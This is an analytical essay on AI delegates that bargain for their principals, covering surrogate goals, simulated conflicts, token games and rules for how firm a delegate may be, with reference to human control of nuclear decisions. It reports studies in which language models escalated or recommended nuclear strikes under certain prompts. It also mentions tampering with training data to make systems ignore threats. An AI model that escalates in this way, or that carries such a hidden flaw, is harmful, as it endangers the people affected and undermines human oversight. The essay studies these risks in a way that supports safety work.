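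Suppose both states in the strait dispute demand 60 of the 100, and a war would inflict losses of 40 on each. With an even chance of winning, each would expect 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 from fighting. The states could instead bind themselves to honour the result of a simulated war. If neither backs down, a computer works out who would have won, and they divide the strait accordingly. Neither state destroys anything, so there is still 100 to divide, and each expects 50.

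*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes replacing a war over territory with a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. The paper also shows how a delegate's instructions could include such an agreement. The delegate first checks whether the other delegate is willing to renegotiate. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result would be wasteful and both delegates name the same replacement, they carry out the replacement. Otherwise, the delegate follows its original instructions.

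A delegate that adds this renegotiation clause does no worse when the other side lacks one, provided the other side does not treat it worse for having the clause. When both have matching clauses, neither does worse and they avoid the waste. Assuming delegates are not treated worse for having the clause, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player can always replace a program that lacks it with one that has it, and expect to do at least as well.

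Renegotiation can make a conflict less destructive even if it doesn't bring peace. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs bargain over the values of a successor. One demands 50% of the influence, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Their demands still clash after renegotiation, but they agree to fight for control without the device. Single combat between champions was a human precedent for limiting conflict in this way.

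### Aiming threats at a harmless target

Simulated conflict helps when two demands clash. To deal with threats, a principal can instead give its delegate a surrogate goal, an idea Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017. The delegate then treats some harmless event as if it were as bad as a harmful one, so that an opponent can threaten the harmless event instead.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to respond to a threat to burn $100 exactly as it would to the advertising threat. Threatening to burn the money is then just as likely to make the agent give in, and carrying out the threat would cost Alice the same amount but would not harm Bob.

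Suppose the agent refuses seven such threats out of ten, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in sales. If Alice always carries out a refused threat, the advertisements cost Bob an average of $700 per threat. With the surrogate goal, that loss falls to zero. Bob still has to leave the market three times out of ten, so Alice wins as often as before. Alice has no reason to prefer burning money if it costs her exactly as much as the advertisements, so Bob can have the agent respond to a threat to burn $99 as it would to a threat to run $100 worth of advertisements.

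Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a rule, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all long outdated. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each in two versions, one with an ordinary threat and one with an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the second version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

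They compared four methods:

- **A single prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired responses.
- **A three-step procedure** had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary version, and respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model answering the threat could not see that the original was harmless.
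- **A variant of the three-step procedure** used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Fine-tuning made the responses to the two kinds of threat most similar, with the three-step procedure close behind and the single prompt much worse. The comparison between the two best methods is imperfect because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios under the three-step procedure.

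A surrogate goal can also have side effects. A delegate that wanted to stop people from burning money might waste its principal's resources trying to prevent it. In 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step procedure shifted the models' choices by roughly 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning. The three-step procedure therefore seems better overall, since a model that detects no surrogate threat answers the original question.

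The experiment shows that a model can respond to two kinds of threat in nearly the same way. It had no live opponents, so it can't show whether opponents would switch to the harmless threat. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real firm might respond to hostile advertisements with its own campaign. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be.

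### Would cheaper deadlock lead to larger demands?

A state that expects a simulated war instead of a real one has less reason to settle. The table shows what one state can expect in the strait, assuming each keeps 50 when neither demands more.

| This state's choice | Rival settles for 50 | Rival demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Settle for 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Demand 60, with a real war if demands clash | 60 | 10 |
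| Demand 60, with a simulated war if demands clash | 60 | 50 |

If incompatible demands lead to a real war, the state should demand 60 only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also demand 60 is below 25%. If they lead to a simulated war instead, demanding 60 is better whatever the rival does. Two equally strong states that both demand 60 still average 50 each. But a weaker state with a 30% chance of winning would expect only 30 from the simulation, and would regret joining if its stronger rival had otherwise been willing to split the strait evenly. A delegate used to demanding 60 may also face one that never agreed to a simulation, in which case incompatible demands would lead to a real war.

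The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that parties should join only if doing so does not raise the other side's demands. It considers two versions of this condition. Under "participation independence", a delegate demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not joined. "Foreknowledge independence" is stricter, and requires the delegate to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not join.

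A delegate can meet the first condition but fail the second. It might fix its demand at 60% for every rival because it expects most of them to accept simulations, even though it would have demanded only 50% from a rival it knew would refuse. That rival gains nothing by refusing, so the first condition holds. But the higher demand makes a real war with that rival more likely. The Center has not settled whether parties need the stricter condition.

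### Keeping the incentives the same

Another approach is to reduce the harm from a clash and the reward for winning in the same proportion. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) does this for a dispute much like the one over the strait, in which melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each country can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. Each could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but neither would do so alone because of the international outrage.

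The countries agree to play a "token game" first. Each secretly writes down "announcement" or "navy", and they reveal their answers at the same time. They have already agreed what each combination of choices will lead to in the real seaway.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original dispute | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| One chooses navy | 5 for the navy, 0 for the other | 5 for the navy, 2 for the other |
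| Both choose navy | −10 each | −4 each |

Every payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2. (For two navies, the paper's table gives −5.5, but its formula gives −4.) No result is worse for either country than before, and most are better. The extra value comes from arrangements in which both countries claim the whole seaway. These are worth more in total, but neither country would choose them by itself.

Since every difference between payoffs shrinks by the same 40%, neither country has a reason to be firmer in the token game. In the mixed equilibrium, each sends its navy about 23% of the time in both games. But a token clash must still lead to some real harm. For its payoff to be −4, the countries would have to share the seaway half the time and actually fight the other half. A completely harmless simulation would reduce the damage from each clash further, but it would also remove a reason to avoid clashing.

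### How often are such improvements available?

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) looked for ways to make token games more widely useful. They generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine options per player. Token games alone offered a safe improvement in about 9% of these games. That rose to about 11% when the players could also promise to destroy some of their own gains, and to 46% when they could promise to pay each other.

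The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because in about 71% of the games that payments improved, only one player gained and the other lost nothing. The games also used random payoffs, so they are weak evidence of how many real disputes could benefit. In the simple game of chicken set out earlier, payments do not help at all, because every outcome except the crash has the same total value and the players have nothing extra to share.

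For such games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outside investor. In their version of chicken, each player gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players make their choices in a token game. Whatever they choose, they avoid a real crash and carry out an outcome worth 6 in total. If both dared, they pay the investor 24 and end up with −9 each, as they would have after a crash.

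The investor buys the right to this payment in advance. If each player is expected to dare one time in six, both will dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players share that price. Daring is as risky for them as before, but when both dare, they pay the investor instead of crashing. This scheme can improve almost any game in which some outcomes waste value, as long as an investor is willing to buy the right.

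Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer any amount without loss. Two firms facing a strike might come close to this. Two nuclear powers could not make a payment as large as the damage from a nuclear war, so the scheme is least practical where deadlock would do the most damage.

### Disagreeing about the improvement

The parties may start a new dispute over which improvement to adopt. In the strait, the state with more ships might want a simulated naval battle, while its rival prefers a coin toss. Payments make this more likely. In the random games, the players favoured different mutually beneficial improvements about 3% of the time with plain token games and 8% with payments.

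DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each delegate announces a set of replacements it would accept, and they carry out one that appears in both sets. Each set includes a fallback that gives the other side no more than it would get by conceding completely. Suppose the only peaceful outcomes on offer are 60–40 and 40–60. Each state can then safely accept a fallback of 40 each, even if that means leaving a fifth of the strait unused. Both get 40 instead of the 10 they would expect from war, without having to agree on anything better.

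A more generous fallback might encourage holding out. If a state offered an even split whenever talks failed, its rival would have a reason to reject 60–40 and wait for 50. With a fallback of 40 each, a rival facing a firm opponent does no better by holding out than by giving way. Graded refusal works similarly, since it also keeps the other side from gaining by demanding too much. But because the rival does no worse by holding out, the fallback still needs to be combined with limits on how the parties set their demands.

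The proof also assumes that delegates can read each other's programs exactly and that neither expects the other to punish it for offering the fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk now thinks one of the algorithms needs reworking. That algorithm makes its offer unconditionally, so an opponent loses little by asking for more.

### Can the parties check and enforce the agreement?

Some of these proposals need far more transparency than others. Alice can rely on a surrogate goal only if she believes that Bob's agent responds to burned money as it would to hostile advertisements. A state can rely on participation independence only if it knows what its rival would have demanded in a situation that never happened. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying whether handing all later bargaining to a delegate with a surrogate goal would be easier to verify.

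Token games avoid much of this difficulty. Sauerberg and Oesterheld designed them so that an observer can tell afterwards whether each party did what it promised. The parties only need to reveal their written choices, use a source of random numbers that both can check, and carry out the result. Nobody has to inspect a delegate's reasoning, and human negotiators could also play. Two firms could write the rules into a contract and enforce it in court.

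Detecting a broken promise is less useful when no court can enforce the promise. If the winner of a simulated war takes the whole strait, the loser gets nothing and would do better to start a real war, which is worth 10 to it. The agreement is more likely to last if the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, because the loser would then give up 40 for a war worth 10. Each state still expects 50 beforehand. A simulation also needs accurate information about both sides' forces, which states often hide. DiGiovanni's bargaining model leaves out private information and assumes that commitments are fully credible. DiGiovanni expects relaxing these assumptions would not greatly change the case for safe Pareto improvements, but they are large assumptions to make about hostile states.

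The order in which a delegate makes its commitments also matters. If it has already locked in a demand of 60% with war as the only fallback, it cannot add a simulation later. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that developers could rule out improvements by accident. For example, a seemingly prudent rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had cut it off from everyone who could approve. The Center suggests a narrow exception for that case. A principal that expects to be reachable can more simply settle the fallback before it lets the delegate commit to any demand.

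## What should an AI delegate's firmness depend on?

Even if two delegates have agreed on a harmless fallback, each principal must still decide how hard its delegate may bargain. Under a fixed rule, the delegate is equally firm in every dispute. Under a sliding rule, it becomes steadily less firm as the harm its principal would suffer from a deadlock increases. Under a threshold rule, it bargains with ordinary firmness until that harm reaches a set level. Above that level, the delegate may not make irrevocable commitments, and a person decides whether to let the talks fail. All three rules are inferences from bargaining theory and from evidence on crises and AI models, not published standards.

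The fixed rule is the easiest to follow and to check. The delegate doesn't have to estimate the harm from a deadlock, so it can't get the estimate wrong, and an opponent gains nothing by making deadlock look worse. The sliding rule fits the arithmetic best, because the break-even risk falls as the harm from deadlock rises. It also suits the many disputes that lie between a parts order and a war. The threshold rule needs only a rough estimate of which side of the line a dispute falls on, and it keeps the profits of firm bargaining in ordinary trade. Above the line, the principal can still be as firm as it likes, since only the delegate has lost the power to commit.

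### The rules in three disputes

In the valve dispute, the pump maker would save $50,000 at a price of $95 or $100,000 at $90, and would lose $10,000 in a deadlock. In the strait, each state holds half the traffic, wants another 10%, and would lose 1,000 in a large war.

A dispute over gas can fall between a commercial deal and a crisis. Suppose a utility buys nearly all its gas through one pipeline, under a contract that ends on 31 December. The supplier's latest offer would save the utility $20 million compared with the old terms, and the utility hopes to save another $10 million by holding out. If the gas stops, the utility will lose $170 million in emergency purchases and compensation.

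The table shows what happens if the delegate's ordinary firmness adds 10 percentage points to the chance of deadlock in each dispute.

| Dispute | Value of settling now | Average value of holding out | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve contract | $50,000 | $89,000 | 45% |
| Gas supply | $20 million | $10 million | 5% |
| Strait | 0 | −91 | 1% |

The fixed rule earns the pump maker an extra $39,000 on average, but it halves what the utility can expect. In the strait, a state that follows the rule loses an average of 91 in pursuit of a gain of 10. A reputation for firmness could make up for that loss only by deterring at least ten later demands of the same size. A state that took a 10% risk of war in each of ten disputes would have a 65% chance of fighting at least one war. The principal could instead choose a fixed level of firmness low enough for the strait, but its delegate would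 then accept $95 for the valves and give up most of the extra $39,000.

A delegate on the sliding rule holds out only while the added risk is below the break-even risk. It can be firmer than usual over the valves, but it must keep the added risk below half the usual level over the gas and to about a tenth of the usual level in the strait. If the utility also counts harm to households, valued at $1.8 billion, its limit falls from 5% to 0.5%.

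For the threshold rule, the principal needs to know where ordinary firmness stops paying. By the break-even formula, holding out at an added risk of *p* pays only while

*L* < *g*/*p* − (*s* + *g*)

At a 10% risk, this limit is $400,000 for the valves, $70 million for the gas and 90 for the strait. The actual deadlock costs are $10,000, $170 million and 1,000, so only the valve dispute falls below its limit. A cautious principal could set each threshold at a tenth of its limit and get the same three answers.

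### Which part of firmness has to change?

Commitment is the kind of firmness that has to change first, because two incompatible commitments produce a deadlock however terrible the result. A delegate can still withdraw a large demand it has not committed to, or speed up slow concessions. Suppose two delegates each commit to getting 60% of the strait in one dispute out of ten, without seeing what the other has done. Both commit, and so deadlock, in 1% of disputes. If each loses 1,000 in a deadlock, its average loss is 10 per dispute, which is as much as it hoped to win.

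The pace of concessions matters most when talks automatically end in deadlock at a deadline. Suppose the gas talks last 30 days and the utility's delegate concedes late, following the curve with *k* = 4. Two days before the contract ends, the delegate has made only about 76% of the concessions it is willing to make. If the supplier's board needs two days to approve a new price, any agreement that depends on the remaining 24% will come too late, and households will lose their heating even though both companies would have signed. A delegate that conceded steadily would have made about 93% of its concessions by then.

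The threshold rule as first stated doesn't address the pace of talks, so it needs an addition here. The two companies could agree in advance to extend the old contract a week at a time if talks run late. Without an extension, an executive who is asleep or undecided at midnight has in effect let the talks fail.

The demand may not have to change much. In the crises that Danilovic and Clare studied, states that combined firmness with flexibility tended to settle peacefully, and Kennedy never dropped the demand that the missiles leave Cuba. A state can therefore insist on keeping its half of the strait while its delegate offers joint patrols and commits to nothing. Asking for 60% is riskier, since ambitious demands tend to anger the other side. A state that makes its demand by sending in the army also commits itself.

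| Rule | Valve contract | Gas supply | Strait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Usual demand, late concessions, commitments allowed | The same | The same |
| Sliding | No need to soften | Smaller demand, earlier concessions, few commitments | Little beyond the existing half, early concessions, almost no commitments |
| Threshold, with the addition on pace | Same as the fixed rule | Usual demand, steady concessions; only an executive may bind the utility or let the contract lapse | Usual demand, no late rush; only ministers may issue an ultimatum or break off talks |

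In the strait, talks can also fail by accident, because two ships may collide. The person in charge therefore has to approve any step that raises the risk of war, such as closing a shipping lane, as well as any decision to end the talks. A threshold rule that covered only formal commitments would still let the delegate practise brinkmanship.

### When the delegate misjudges the deadlock cost

The sliding rule depends on the delegate's estimate of what a war would cost, which is the hardest estimate to make. Suppose a delegate thinks that a war over the strait would probably be short and cost its state 30, but might spread and cost 1,000. Holding out at a 10% risk of war is worth 6 on average if the war would be short, and −91 if it would spread. At that risk, the delegate should hold out only if it is at least 94% sure that the war would stay small. If it used only its most likely estimate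 of 30, it would accept risks of up to 25%.

The same mistake can make the threshold rule fail. A government that expected a short war would put its cost at 30, which is below the limit of 90, and let its delegate commit. If the threshold were a tenth of the limit, or 9, the dispute would still go to a person. A lower threshold means people will review more harmless disputes, but losing an hour to each is better than risking a war because a delegate wrongly kept control.

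AI models do not reliably judge these harms. A sliding rule written into a prompt as "be more careful when the stakes are high" could even backfire, since prompts that stressed the danger and mentioned a nuclear strike made some models more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues also cite research in which rewording the description of a military crisis, or just running the same scenario again, changed the models' decisions. They also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

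*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes two further sources of error. Little data on nuclear crises exists to train or test a model, so a system that does well in simulations may perform poorly in a real crisis. An adversary could also tamper with the training data, for example to make a system ignore certain threats, and the change might stay hidden until a crisis.

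### When the opponent raises the stakes on purpose

A rival may exaggerate how bad deadlock would be. If it persuades a delegate on the sliding rule that war would mean a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the delegate's limit drops from about 9% to 1%, and the rival has given up nothing by lying. The delegate can partly guard against this by relying on evidence its principal can verify, such as satellite images or storage levels.

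Real increases are harder to deal with, because the harm would be just as great whoever caused it. A gas supplier might drag out the talks until January, when the utility most needs gas. The utility's best defence is to reduce its own deadlock cost. Storing enough gas to cut that cost from $170 million to $20 million would raise its break-even risk from 5% to 20%. The utility could then hold out at a 10% risk, which would be worth $25 million on average, compared with $20 million for settling.

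The threshold rule can give a rival a reason to escalate. If the rival knows that the delegate loses its power to commit once the deadlock cost passes 90, and the cost is now 80, it may install one more missile battery to push the cost past 90. The rival gains a great deal from this if ministers always give way once the delegate calls them in, but much less if they are prepared to be firm themselves. The state also gives up some credibility by keeping people in charge, since Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence that automated threats are more convincing. The state could keep its threshold secret, but the rival would then not know that the delegate was unable to lock itself in, and might rush to commit first.

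The hardest opponent is one with little to lose, such as criminals who encrypt a hospital's records. A sliding rule based only on the hospital's own loss makes the hospital an ideal target. The fixed rule does best here because extortionists have no reason to attack if they know the delegate refuses everyone, though patients suffer if an attack comes anyway. Graded refusal is a compromise between the two rules.

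A delegate's firmness should therefore depend on how much deadlock would harm each side. The harm to its own side determines how much risk the delegate can reasonably take for better terms. The harm to the opponent determines how often the delegate must refuse an excessive demand to make that demand unprofitable. If these two requirements conflict, as they do for the hospital, no level of firmness satisfies both. The hospital has to change how much harm deadlock would do, for instance by keeping copies of its records where the criminals cannot reach them.

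This conflict remains under the threshold rule. A hospital director who must choose between paying and letting patients go untreated will nearly always pay, and the criminals know it. A board that wants to refuse some demands has to set that policy before an attack and make it hard for the director to abandon. People have to make this commitment because the rule doesn't allow the hospital's AI delegate to make it.

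### When a dispute grows by small steps

Suppose a state requires a minister's approval for any step with an expected loss above 10. In the strait, a step that adds a 0.5% risk of a war with a loss of 1,000 has an expected loss of 5, so the delegate can take it alone. Over weeks of brinkmanship, twenty such steps add up to a nearly 10% risk of war without anybody's approval. If the limit instead applies to the running total of expected losses, the delegate must ask before its third step.

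The deadlock cost can also grow gradually. A quarrel over fishing licences might start with a deadlock cost of 5, which rises by a fifth with every arrest, patrol and counter-patrol. After 16 steps, the cost is 92, above the limit of 90. But no single step has added more than about 15, so a delegate that compares each step only with the previous one will notice nothing unusual. It has to measure the cost against the position before the dispute.

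The sliding rule works better when deadlock becomes more damaging over time, because the delegate softens a little at each step. It does not help when the potential damage stays the same but the risk accumulates, because the delegate may judge each week's risk acceptable by itself. Under the fixed rule, the delegate never softens, so any restraint has to come from the other side.

### When a commercial delegate handles a crisis

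A developer who trains a delegate on thousands of commercial deals may teach it, correctly, that holding out gets better terms. If the worst result of any deadlock in the training data was a lost order, the delegate can't have learned from it when this stops being true. Under the fixed rule, it will bargain in the strait as it did in commercial deals. Under the sliding rule, it has to extrapolate from losing thousands of dollars to losing thousands of lives, and nobody can tell from its commercial record how it will do so.

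Results from Jensen and colleagues suggest that even a closely related test may not predict how a model will act in a crisis. They compared eight models on four kinds of nuclear-policy decision, or 28 pairs of models for each kind. No two models differed significantly on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, but 27 of the 28 pairs did on how far to escalate in a crisis. A government that tested the models only on the first kind of decision would have found them interchangeable, and might have picked one that threatens nuclear force more than twice as often as another.

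The threshold rule works only if someone other than the delegate recognises the crisis. A delegate trained on shipping contracts could mistake a dispute over passage through a strait for a quarrel about fees. The principal can avoid this by listing in advance the kinds of dispute that always go to a person, such as those involving armed forces, household energy or hospital care. Such a list is cruder than a cost estimate, but it does not rely on the delegate's judgement.

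### What governments have said about human control

Governments have adopted something like the threshold rule for the use of nuclear weapons. When US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024, both affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never said this before. Two months earlier, about 60 countries had made a similar pledge at a summit in Seoul, but China did not sign it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

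Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Israel and North Korea are not on their list.

Some of these statements cover more than the final order. France and Britain promise human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The White House likewise prohibits using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons, in a passage quoted in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026). Section 1638 of Congress's 2025 defence act allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to people, according to *U.S. Sets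 Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision. An American policy text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, refers to "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision, so silence would not count as approval.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but it is not binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Six opposed it, including the United States, Britain and France, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

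The vote does not mean that these states reject human control. According to RSIS, the three Western powers objected that the text left out the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command. Russia wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter among themselves first, and Pakistan thought the resolution omitted other risks. But they do seem unwilling to let other countries set the terms. According to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), all nine stayed away from a conference that ended on 4 December 2026, where the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control. Five of the nine belong to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty as recognised nuclear powers, but its review conference earlier that year failed to address AI and nuclear weapons at all, according to the Arms Control Association's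 *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

These commitments cover only nuclear weapons. They do not settle who may send a warship through the strait, issue an ultimatum or let talks lapse, although any of those steps could lead to the nuclear decision they reserve for a person. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a plan to develop rules by 2028 but no firm limits. Extending human control to a delegate's commitments in any grave dispute is therefore an inference from the reasons behind the nuclear statements, and no government quoted here has promised it.

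Human control can also exist in name only. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying that AI is now integral to their mission. Kimball warns that faster operations may weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. RSIS adds that officers under pressure may rely too heavily on a model's advice because it looks more objective than a colleague's. In the strait, a minister who gets two minutes and a single recommendation to break off talks has the final say but little real control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. For a delegate, these might include a minimum review time, at least one alternative that keeps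 the talks going, and a default of continued talks if nobody answers.

Ministers could also use AI to explore a crisis before they have to decide. *ARENA* (2026), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, is a simulator in which AI agents play political leaders. HCSS used it to study how a ceasefire in Ukraine might break down, running 16 scenarios ten times each. It says the simulator is not a forecasting tool and offers the findings as hypotheses for discussion. That caution is justified because ten runs can easily miss a rare outcome. If an outcome had a 1% chance of occurring in each run, there would be about a 90% chance of not seeing it in ten runs. To be 95% confident that the risk of war was below 1%, roughly the limit in the strait, a government would need about 300 runs without a war, and the estimate would apply to the real crisis only if the simulated leaders behaved like the real ones.
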